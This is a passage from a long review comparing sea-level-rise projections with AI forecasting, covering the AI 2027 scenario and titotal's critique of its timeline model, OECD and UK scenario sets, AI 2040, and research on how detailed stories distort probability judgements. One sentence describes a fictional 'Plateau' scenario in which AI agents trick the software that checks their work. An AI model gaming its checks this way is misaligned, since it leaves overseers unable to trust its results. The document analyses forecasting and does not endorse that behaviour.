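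In 2019 Detlef Stammer and colleagues proposed a general framework for such estimates. It combines conditional statements about each process with physical limits, and leaves room for users who tolerate different amounts of risk. They did not try to agree on one set of numbers. Scientists and coastal planners who worked together on the problem did publish numbers in 2022:

| Warming or emissions | High-end rise by 2100 | High-end rise by 2300 |
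|---|---|---|
| About 2°C of warming | 0.9 metres | 2.5 metres |
| Very high emissions | 1.6 metres | 10.4 metres |

For very high emissions, the figure for 2100 lies between the top of the IPCC's likely range and its storyline. The timing of Antarctic ice-shelf collapse matters more in these estimates than the instabilities that dominated earlier ones. In the table, the difference due to emissions grows from 0.7 metres in 2100 to almost 8 metres in 2300.

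One danger of high-end estimates is that people treat them as forecasts. Curry, who has often criticised the IPCC, complains that barely possible values now drive local plans. She cites a California commission that told coastal cities to prepare for ten feet (about 3 metres) of sea-level rise. Kopp and colleagues distinguish projections, which describe the future, from scenarios, which are reference points for decisions. A city can sensibly test an evacuation plan against 3 metres without expecting that much. But if it makes every new house meet the same standard, it may spend heavily on a danger that most of its advisers consider remote.

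### Sorting scenarios by possibility

Curry instead sorts outcomes by how well current knowledge supports their possibility, without giving them probabilities. She builds on the philosopher Gregor Betz, who described two rules for deciding which scenarios count as possible. The stricter rule accepts only scenarios that existing knowledge shows could happen, while the looser one accepts any scenario that hasn't been shown to conflict with existing knowledge. Betz thinks the stricter rule explains the IPCC's choice in 2007, because the authors had no model from which to infer a rapid loss of ice.

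Curry uses both rules and sorts the possible rise during the 21st century as follows:

| Rise by 2100 | Curry's category | Her main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 metres | Corroborated possibility | It has happened before |
| 0.3 to 0.63 metres | Verified possibility | It is consistent with well-supported knowledge |
| 0.63 to 1.6 metres | Unverified possibility | It depends on less secure models |
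| 1.6 to 2.5 metres | Borderline impossible | Experts dispute whether it fits existing knowledge |
| Above 2.5 metres | Impossible | It conflicts with existing knowledge |

For an airport or a nuclear power station near the coast, the planner would provisionally allow for 1 to 1.6 metres of sea-level rise and keep the option of adding defences later. The categories are useful because they give her a reason to take each value seriously. A rise that has occurred before should be treated differently from one that appears only in a disputed model, even if both are described as something that "cannot be ruled out".

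Her boundaries are harder to accept than her categories, and she acknowledges that they are one person's judgement. She argues that the highest values require a chain of extremely unlikely events that is arguably impossible as a whole. Five independent events with a 10% chance each would all happen one time in 100,000, which is still possible. The events in this chain are also related, because the same warming drives them and the loss of an ice shelf makes the next step easier. If the first event had a 10% chance and each later one had a 60% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be about 1.3%, more than a thousand times higher.

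Studies of past warm periods suggest that a sea-level rise of more than about 1.8 metres by 2100 would require ice losses unprecedented in those periods. But about 14,500 years ago the sea rose faster than that, by 14 to 18 metres in roughly 340 years, or more than 40 millimetres a year. That episode is a reason to take the high projections more seriously if the water came from Antarctica, but it is a poor guide to this century if much of it came from ice sheets in North America and Eurasia that no longer exist.

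### How far the precedent applies to AI

Automated AI research plays much the same role in AI forecasts as Antarctic ice does in sea-level forecasts. Forecasters in both fields can extend some trends with fair confidence, but one feedback could make the outcome far more extreme. Epoch AI's forecast of computing power in 2030 is structured like the IPCC's 2007 table. It extends current growth and adds that automated AI research could change the course of development altogether. Readers could mistake the top of such a forecast for a maximum. Forecasters can make this less likely if, next to the number, they state which feedback it excludes and give a storyline for that feedback.

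The IPCC's label for its storyline, "low-likelihood", would be harder to apply to an acceleration in AI progress. METR estimates that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic, and Lifland responded to that assessment by moving his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Presenting acceleration as a remote possibility would repeat the mistake of the early IPCC reports, which treated a process that was not understood as an improbable one.

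Sea-level scientists also have better evidence than AI forecasters for limiting the extremes. They can calculate the minimum height of an ice cliff from the depth of the water, and use the geological record to measure how fast the sea rose when earlier ice sheets collapsed. AI forecasters have no law for calculating how much a gain in software efficiency improves the ability to do research, and no earlier case of machines automating their own development. The history of other technologies can suggest how quickly research gets harder, but it cannot limit the extremes as the geological record does.

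A sea-level forecast can affect the ice only by changing people's emissions, and the IPCC can account for that effect separately by making a projection for each emissions scenario. An AI forecaster can similarly assume that nobody slows development on purpose, but this removes only part of the problem, because companies' decisions are part of the feedback itself. A company that reads a forecast of rapid acceleration may give more of its chips to AI researchers, bringing the acceleration closer, or it may pause training out of alarm.

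The Dutch can revise their plans as new evidence arrives because the sea rises slowly enough that they have decades to respond. In the earlier growth equation, weak and strong feedback were hard to tell apart after one year but had led to very different outcomes by the fourth. An AI planner who copied the Dutch approach would need to prepare most of the response before measurements showed which storyline was coming true.

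## Scenario storylines in AI forecasting

An AI storyline has to describe people's decisions as well as the technology, because companies and governments can speed up automated research or hold it back. Writers have tried two main designs. One follows a single course of events in detail, so that readers can see how each event leads to the next; *AI 2027* is the best-known example. The other sketches several courses of events more roughly, as in a 2026 study for the OECD, so that readers can prepare for more than one.

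### How *AI 2027* came together

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They were not aiming for any particular ending, but once they had one, they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. They revised this branch several times. The published story has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

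The team drew on extrapolated trends, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, and comments from more than 100 people. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which players act as companies and governments responding to events. These games can reveal moves that a writer working alone would miss. They are weaker evidence about the technology, because the organisers usually decide what the AI can do. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

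One member of the team had already written a shorter story, in August 2021, about the years to 2026. He correctly predicted American limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and AI systems that reason step by step, but by the team's own account he also got many things wrong. This record is encouraging, but the team chose which successes to list.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In 2025, AI agents are unreliable personal assistants, but specialised agents are starting to change how people code and do research. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres, which allow it to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times the computation used for GPT-4. In titotal's summary of the rest, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the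 whole economy within a year or two. Government policy then determines whether it kills everyone.

Automated research makes the plot so fast. Without it, OpenBrain could still build bigger data centres and sell better assistants, but there would be no obvious path from unreliable agents to superintelligence in two years.

### What *AI 2027* claimed

Kokotajlo and colleagues called *AI 2027* their "best guess" and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Climate scientists make no such claim for their storylines, so *AI 2027* is not a storyline in the strict sense. It attaches no percentage to its plot, but a reader could reasonably conclude that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought events would go roughly this way.

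The two endings complicate this, since at most one can come true. The authors reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so it is more plausibly their best guess. They wrote the slowdown ending to show things going better. It is closer to a storyline in the strict sense, because it shows what could follow if people chose to slow down.

On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. A lopsided distribution alone can put the median after the most likely year, but writing a story one period at a time can also make it reach its end too soon. Suppose a story has ten steps, each of which usually takes three months but has a 20% chance of taking fifteen. A writer who picks the likelier duration every time will reach the end after 30 months. The median for the whole sequence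 is 54 months, because a couple of steps will probably run late even though each one is unlikely to.

Many people had encountered the story before the note appeared. titotal quotes the team's report that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks and that team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A video about the story had millions of views. The title and the authors' stated aim of accuracy encouraged the media to treat 2027 as a precise prediction.

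AI 2027 gives two reasons for its level of detail. Working out a whole sequence of events made its writers notice questions they had not considered, and concrete predictions allow people to judge years later who was right. The first benefit doesn't require the story to be likely, but the second does, because there is little point in scoring a story that its writers never expected to happen. The writers also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

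### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with five research supplements and simulation code. titotal, a physicist who works with computer models, thought it might have succeeded because it combined a gripping story with apparently rigorous research. He examined one supplement, which estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The argument for the story starts with this step, because AI has to become very good at research before it can speed research up.

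The supplement used two methods, and the simpler one shows the problem well. It extends the trend in METR's time horizon, in this case the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasters started from 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% chance that later doublings would take equally long, and about a 40% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the horizon after t months is

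15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

This has the same form as the earlier growth equation, with s at about 0.15, so it becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal pointed out that this happens regardless of where the curve starts or how capable a superhuman coder has to be. One of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, while the other, Lifland, thought it needed 10 years. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach each requirement, counting a month as 167 hours of work. It leaves out the model's later adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.

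| Horizon required | Months needed if doublings stay equally long | Months needed if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 1 trillion years | 238 | 45 |

On the accelerating curve, even an absurd requirement of a trillion years delays the superhuman coder by only eight months compared with Lifland's requirement. The starting point also had little effect on the most likely arrival date, which stayed in the middle of 2026 when a reader of the forecast changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. But the median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulations with steady doubling were much slower.

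The original model did not vary the 10% figure, although its result depends heavily on it. With a requirement of 10 years, 5% would give about 51 months and 20% about 22 months. titotal found no good reason for choosing 10%, or this curve over the many others that grow faster than exponentially.

The forecasters gave three arguments for acceleration. First, they thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Second, the forecasters cited a recent speed-up. METR had found a doubling time of 7 months for 2019–2025 but 3.5 months for 2024–2025. This evidence came from few data points, and a new training method could have caused a single jump. Third, they argued that companies had begun releasing models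 sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary", and admitted that a graph they had publicised did not closely match the model's typical output. They kept their main conclusion. An updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They argued that even someone who was sure the trend had no built-in acceleration would get more than 10% if they accepted the rest of the model.

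They also defended the decision to publish, arguing that the data could not show how important factors such as automated research would affect the trend, and that leaving those factors out would have made the forecast worse. They considered their model the least bad one available and challenged critics to build a better one. This is a reasonable defence of attempting a forecast, but not of the precision of the result. If the best available model depends on an arbitrary curve, forecasters can publish a range of dates for several curves instead of one distribution. The supplement partly addressed this problem by presenting different people's forecasts side by side.

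titotal's critique damages the model far more than the story. He deliberately did not address the other supplements, and his objections do not cover what happens after a superhuman coder exists, such as how rivals would react or whether a government would step in. The critique changes nothing for readers who treat the coder's arrival in 2027 as an assumption, but it removes much of the support for the date for those who took it as a finding. The second reading is fair because the authors say they aimed for accuracy, so the critique also weakens the story as a forecast.

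METR's assessment of Anthropic has since supported the date. But it measured how fast the company was improving its models, so it can't show that the disputed curve was right.

### Four paths to 2030

In the OECD study *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths but decline to say how likely any of them is. They reviewed research published up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and asked a larger OECD expert group to comment on drafts. They extrapolated trends mainly to make the paths concrete.

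Each path is described with ratings of AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and handling physical objects. A 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. By 2030 the scores hardly change on the first path, while on the fourth they reach 5 for every ability except the two that involve robots.

| Path | AI in 2030 | Software tasks that AI completes half the time | Historical comparison |
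|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like 2025, and still dependent on detailed human help | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | 2 days | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries ran out |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that needs only general direction | 24 days | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
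| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at almost all mental work | More than a month | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster |

The study converts minutes into 24-hour days, so its task lengths are easy to misread. A task of "24 days" is 576 hours of work, which would take someone working forty hours a week more than three months.

Hobbs and colleagues list arguments for and against each path. In favour of acceleration, AI systems had already found better algorithms for training AI and running data centres. Against it, new ideas might get harder to find, or companies might lack the computing power to test them. Experiments on AI assistance for programmers gave mixed results. Randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found that AI assistants made programmers 26% faster, and a separate study found a 30% gain. In another trial, experienced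 developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up.

Each path also has two variants in which abilities advance unevenly. In one, AI becomes creative and good at monitoring its own work but still can't learn much after training, so it fails at jobs that require learning while doing them. Such variants help planners whose problem depends on one ability. For example, a ministry worried about factory jobs needs to know about progress in robotics more than in mathematics.

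The levels of performance that the experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle paths, though all of the experts considered a wide range plausible. A planner could reasonably treat stalling and acceleration as less likely than the middle paths, but Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any path.

Their accelerating path uses the same rule as the disputed curve in *AI 2027*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. They call this figure "relatively arbitrary" and test alternatives. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, AI would reach the capabilities of the fourth path in 2027. At 3% it would do so in 2034, and with steady doubling in 2037. Their curve also becomes infinite, after 70 months, in 2031. They avoid this problem by ending the study in 2030 and not extending the curve beyond month-long tasks. The arbitrary figure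 also matters less here because it illustrates one of four paths and does not determine a probability.

The stalling path assumes that progress stops shortly after 2025, but METR found that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast in the following year as they had before. Progress could still stall later, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off. Someone using the study now should keep the shape of the path but start the plateau at a higher level.

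### How governments use the ranges

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the four paths, which its writers worked on with the OECD. It uses the range to warn policymakers against both underestimating abilities that are emerging quickly and overreacting to technical advances that turn out to have few practical uses. It proposes contingency planning for several scenarios.

It also describes the evidence on automated research as "minimal", a judgement that predates METR's assessment of Anthropic. It cites one result that shows how a scenario can help a forecaster. In METR's pilot study, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18% when asked to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. A planner who sees that condition come true knows roughly how those forecasters would revise their estimate.

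*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, is meant to give departments a common starting point for thinking about AI. Its scenarios are explicitly not predictions, and the real future may combine parts of several. Without a shared set, the transport ministry might assume that AI stalls while the labour ministry assumes that it accelerates, and their plans could conflict without anyone noticing why.

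Coarse paths are less helpful for understanding causes. The OECD's fourth path attributes acceleration to a combination of larger training runs, new breakthroughs and AI's growing contribution to research. A planner can't tell from this whether a limit on chips would stop the acceleration or barely affect it. *AI 2027* describes the mechanism in much more detail, but it doesn't include a future in which AI stalls, so a planner who read only that report couldn't test a plan against one.

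*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a compromise between the two designs. It contains several stories, each with two endings. In one called "Plateau", a shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, and Europe gains ground with small, cheap models. Readers can follow the causes, as in *AI 2027*, and compare different futures, as in the OECD study, but several stories take more work to write and read than one.

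### Planning without a single date

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of choosing a date and optimising for it. They compare this to military planning. Defence officials disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare for one because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. In the same way, officials could stop debating when AGI will arrive and ask how to prepare for several possible futures, giving priority to serious ones that nobody has planned for.

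If a ministry accepts a median forecast of 2035 for AGI and schedules its safeguards for 2034, there is almost a 50% chance that they will be late. By also working through a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2029, the ministry may find that some safeguards take five years and have to begin now, while others take six months and can wait.

Sarma and colleagues want planners to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Their examples include AI completing weeks-long software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind slower scenarios. Sarma and colleagues would also time each policy according to the evidence most relevant to it. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, whereas help for displaced workers can respond to changes in the job market.

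They think officials have ignored many forecasts because a probability alone doesn't show what a decision would change. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether her policy would make it 10% or leave it at 20%. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as estimates of how a date would change under different levels of investment or diplomatic agreements.

The Taiwan comparison is helpful but makes the problem look easier than it is. Military planners know the geography and can count ships, whereas AI planners disagree about the basic mechanism and so can write many more plausible scenarios than they can afford to prepare for. Deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for takes at least a rough judgement of probability. The advice becomes weaker as preparations cost more and help in fewer scenarios.

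RAND discloses that language models wrote most of the first draft of this review and that its researchers directed, checked and revised the text. This is a reason to check the review's factual claims carefully, but it matters little for the argument about planning, which readers can judge for themselves.

### A storyline that recommends

Members of the AI Futures Project have also used a story to argue for a policy. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2029 agreement between the United States and China to avoid a reckless race. Under the agreement, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and all AI research becomes public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each country can destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down.

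The year in this title has a different meaning from the one in *AI 2027*. Larsen and colleagues think that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than people within one to ten years, and they want governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. The difference between the titles therefore does not mean that the group moved its forecast back by thirteen years.

They call the story "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but they also predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan. The story is therefore a conditional forecast, and a critic can accept that governments are unlikely to sign such a deal and still dispute the predicted outcome.

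They use a story because of what they call "scenario scrutiny", the idea that anyone with a policy proposal should try to write a detailed, plausible account of it succeeding. They think most AI proposals fail this test, because the writer discovers side effects or finds that some necessary step has no believable cause. For instance, a proposal to limit training runs might sound workable until its author has to write the scene in which an inspector finds a hidden data centre and must decide whom to tell.

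A scenario is a demanding test of a policy only if the writer is honest about the difficulties. An author who wants the policy to succeed also controls the other characters, and can have a foreign government agree at the right moment. *AI 2040* has countries adopt its plan imperfectly and "only in the nick of time", and compares the plan with four alternatives. These choices make the story more believable, but a sceptic would learn more by writing the scenes in which the plan fails.

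### Three invented storylines for automated research

The following three storylines are invented for illustration. They all begin at a company whose AI systems already do most of its routine research, but they rest on different assumptions about what limits further progress.

In the first storyline, the acceleration fizzles out because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. During the first year, AI researchers make impressive progress by working through a backlog of improvements that people never had time to try. Then the backlog runs out, and AI is less help with the remaining problems, which require good judgement about which questions to ask. If s is −0.2 and g₀ is 1 in the growth equation, the first threefold improvement in software takes 15 months, the second 18 and the third 23. The first sign of trouble is that a smaller share of the company's ideas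 work, even though it tests more of them every month.

The second storyline assumes that AI can do all the thinking but that thinking can't replace experiments, so computing power limits progress. AI researchers soon propose improvements much faster than the company's chips can test them, and adding researchers or making them more capable achieves little. Progress comes in steps, one after each new data centre opens, and a delay at a chip factory slows it within months. The first sign of this limit is a growing queue for experiments. Managers respond by switching off some of their AI researchers and using the chips to run tests.

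The third storyline, in which progress runs away, assumes that AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments and that the lessons carry over to large models. Experiments don't have to queue, and each better system finds the next improvement sooner. If s is 0.2, the first threefold improvement takes 12 months, the second 9.5 and the third 7.6, all on the same chips. The company puts off releasing its models because a better version is always a few weeks away, so the public sees less and less of what they can do. The first clear sign is that the second improvement takes less time than the first, although the company has added no staff or chips. Until then, an outsider who sees only test scores could easily mistake this storyline for the fizzle, in which the first improvement takes just three months longer.

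## How detailed stories distort judgements of probability

A storyline about automated research becomes easier to believe as its writer adds details, such as why a company delays releasing its models. But every detail that could turn out wrong makes the whole story less likely. The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, because every future that contains both also contains each of them.

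Suppose a storyline has five steps, each with an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding a sixth step at 80% would lower it to about 26%. A reader who finds every step likely may conclude that the whole story is likely too, although at least one step will probably not happen.

People who defend detailed scenarios usually answer that the steps are positively correlated, so each becomes more likely if the others happen. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, each of the five steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if they can't, each has a 50% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises from 33% to 53%. The chance that none happens also rises, from 0.03% to 1%. However strong the correlation, the whole story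 can't be more likely than 80%, the chance of any single step.

This defence fails if the writer's probabilities already account for the correlation between steps. A writer who works through a story one period at a time, as the *AI 2027* team did, naturally estimates how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened. If she gives each of five steps an 80% chance in this way, the whole story has a 33% chance, whether or not the steps are correlated.

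The ending can be much more likely than the story that leads to it. If the five-step story has a 33% chance and other routes to the same ending have a combined 30% chance, the ending has a 63% chance. Lifland could therefore concede that many details of *AI 2027* were improbable without giving up its main outcome. A reader can also make opposite mistakes at once by overestimating the chance of the story and overlooking the other routes.

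### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for this error among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

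The effect was smaller in a question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. Forecasters gave the fall a 0.22% chance by itself and a 0.36% chance together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone who imagined such a fall would think of a price rise without being prompted. If so, a scenario raises estimates most when its cause is plausible but doesn't immediately come to mind.

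The Istanbul experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody gave contradictory estimates. The second group may have learned from the scenario about a route to a break in relations that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and 0.47% might have been reasonable. The superpowers did not break off relations in 1983, but that doesn't settle which estimate was better, because both implied that a break almost certainly wouldn't happen.

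Other experiments in the same paper show individuals breaking the rule. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% of the students chose it. When the question instead combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the mistake. The same rule applies to both versions, so the link between age and heart attacks probably explains most of the difference. Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both occurring.

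Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. In another group, where the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The motive makes the event less probable because it rules out killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence. AI storylines contain many motives, such as a company skipping a safety test because a competitor is only weeks behind.

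Tversky and Kahneman add that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Each step of a plan is usually likely to succeed, but any of dozens of unlikely problems may make the plan fail. Suppose building a data centre involves twenty independent obstacles, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay. The chance of a delay is 64%, but a story in which any particular obstacle causes one would seem far-fetched. Writers may therefore find it easier to tell a convincing story about fast AI progress than about a delay, even if a delay is more likely.

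### Unpacking an event into cases

A description can change a probability judgement even if it adds no new condition. "Death by accident" and "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" are the same event, but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions, not the events themselves. The judged probability of a description H, compared with an alternative A, is

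s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support for each description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind.

In an invented example, a reader has 3 units of support for "AI progress slows sharply by 2030" and 7 for "it doesn't", so she gives a slowdown a 30% chance. She then reads a list of possible causes, including a shortage of chips, a ban and a financial crash. The list reminds her of evidence she had neglected, which raises the support for a slowdown to 5 and her probability to 42%. If she had instead read a detailed story about rapid progress that raised the support for "it doesn't" to 12, her probability of a slowdown would have fallen to 20%.

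The theory therefore predicts that unpacking an event into cases raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternatives lowers it. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions, and the effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people assign them will add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues later found totals both above and below 100%. A planner therefore can't correct for a story's influence by taking a fixed percentage off everyone's estimate.

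People who judge three or more competing possibilities separately tend to give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts for almost twenty years, used a procedure that discouraged this. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert rated three outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election, and the ratings were supposed to total 10. Organisers of a later forecasting tournament trained some participants to imagine more futures and warned them not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes total more than 100%.

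There seems to be no published experiment on how AI storylines affect readers' probability estimates. Researchers could adapt the Istanbul design by giving one group the whole of *AI 2027* and another a one-page summary. The first group would estimate the chance that AI becomes superintelligent by the route in the story, and the second the chance that it does so by any route. If the first group gave the higher estimate, the story's details would have made a narrower event seem more likely than a broader one that includes it. As in Istanbul, the result would not show whether the summary's readers had underestimated the danger.

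### Morgan and Keith's critique

In 2008 the energy researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines make planners overconfident about future energy use and emissions. Morgan restates the argument in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. Analysts write storylines to widen the range of futures people consider, but added detail makes a story seem more probable and makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to imagine. A planner who reads three vivid accounts of growing electricity demand may therefore consider fewer possibilities than if they had read none.

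Some supporters of scenarios consider their persuasive effect an advantage. Morgan quotes one, Larry Gregory, who wrote that practitioners can use scenarios to "enhance a person's or group's expectancies that an event will occur". Gregory thought this could help a forecast gain acceptance and make clients more committed to acting on it. Morgan found the claim troubling and almost certainly true. A consultant who wants a client to act has a reason to add details even if they don't make the forecast more accurate.

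The critique relies partly on the poor record of energy forecasts. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, 2013) notes that forecasts made between 1960 and 1980 of American energy use in 2000 missed the actual figure, even when they gave fairly wide ranges. But most energy forecasts are single lines on a chart with no story, so their failures can't show that storylines caused the overconfidence. The workshop paper itself asks whether Morgan and Keith's worries about scenarios are "overblown".

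Morgan reports that one of his students, Lynn Kaack, calculated prediction intervals for the US government's coal forecasts that were considerably wider than the range of the government's own scenarios. This shows that a set of scenarios can cover too narrow a range, though these scenarios were alternative sets of numbers more than stories.

Morgan and Keith preferred bounding, in which the analyst lists every development that could raise or lower a quantity, works out how far they could move it, and asks critics to look for omissions. In *Bounding US electricity demand in 2050*, Schweizer and Morgan (2016) split demand into the amount expected from ordinary growth and the new demand that responses to climate change might create. They varied economic growth, energy efficiency and the response to climate change, and got a range of 3,100 to 17,000 terawatt-hours. Electric transport was potentially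 the largest source of new demand.

Nobody is likely to mistake such a range for a prediction, but a power company couldn't build for both ends of it. It would still need to know what could push demand toward 17,000 and how much warning it would get. A list of causes partly answers the first question, but a storyline is better suited to the second because it puts events in order. An analyst using the method also can't include a development that neither she nor her critics think of.

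Authors can also write several storylines that differ sharply. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* built 40 scenarios around four storylines about population, technology, the economy and government. It called every family of scenarios "equally sound" and asked readers to approach the assumptions with an open mind. Using several storylines avoids presenting one vivid future as the obvious one, but readers can still pick a favourite, as they did with a later set of emissions scenarios.

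### How RCP8.5 became the expected future

RCP8.5 has the highest emissions of the four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2010. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that its designers meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual", which suggests the likely result of doing nothing new about climate change. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (2019) that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate damage used the pathway. Critics objected to its assumptions, especially a dramatic expansion of coal use.

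Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, called on researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. This mistake can distort a decision even if every climate model is accurate. Suppose a policy would reduce future damage from 5 units to 3, preventing 2. An analyst who uses a high-end scenario with damage of 10 as the baseline will report that the policy prevents 7.

Defenders of RCP8.5 answered that the pathway had been accurate so far. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that the pathway's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real figure. They also considered it the best match up to mid-century. Compared with an International Energy Agency projection based on existing policies, RCP8.5 was about 235 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide too high by 2050, while a lower pathway, RCP4.5, was about 386 billion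 tonnes too low.

The match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways had barely separated by 2020. The comparison through 2050 is better evidence, but it includes only pathways designed around 2010. Some newer scenarios with lower emissions fit near-term totals much better than the newer version of RCP8.5 does.

Schwalm and his coauthors also argued that climate models leave out some feedbacks. Warming can cause living things and soils to release more carbon, and in an extreme case they could release as much carbon dioxide as people could still emit while keeping warming to 1.5°C. A high-emissions pathway might then give roughly the right warming even if people burn less coal than it assumes. This is a reasonable argument for testing a sea wall or a power station against RCP8.5, but it doesn't make the pathway a good forecast of human emissions. A modeller could instead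 add the missing carbon directly and state how much she assumed.

Others thought the dispute over the label missed the point or could do harm. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) wrote on RealClimate that he would be happy to drop "business as usual" but did not think the change very substantive. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, pointed out that a Wall Street Journal article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Mann's complaint doesn't make RCP8.5 more likely, but it is a fair warning that people can use the correction of an exaggeration to justify complacency.

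Most users of the RCP8.5 climate scenario received it as a set of numbers, so vivid detail can't be the main reason they misread it. The label "business as usual" probably mattered more, because it implied a probability that the scenario's designers had never calculated. The year in the title of *AI 2027* may have had a similar effect. Removing the plot from an AI scenario would therefore not stop people from treating it as the expected future.

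### When vividness corrects a judgement

A story raises the probability a reader gives to an event, which can improve her estimate if it was too low. For example, New York's officials might have protected the new South Ferry subway station if they had pictured the flooded tunnels in more detail. Tversky and Kahneman, despite their criticism, accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability.

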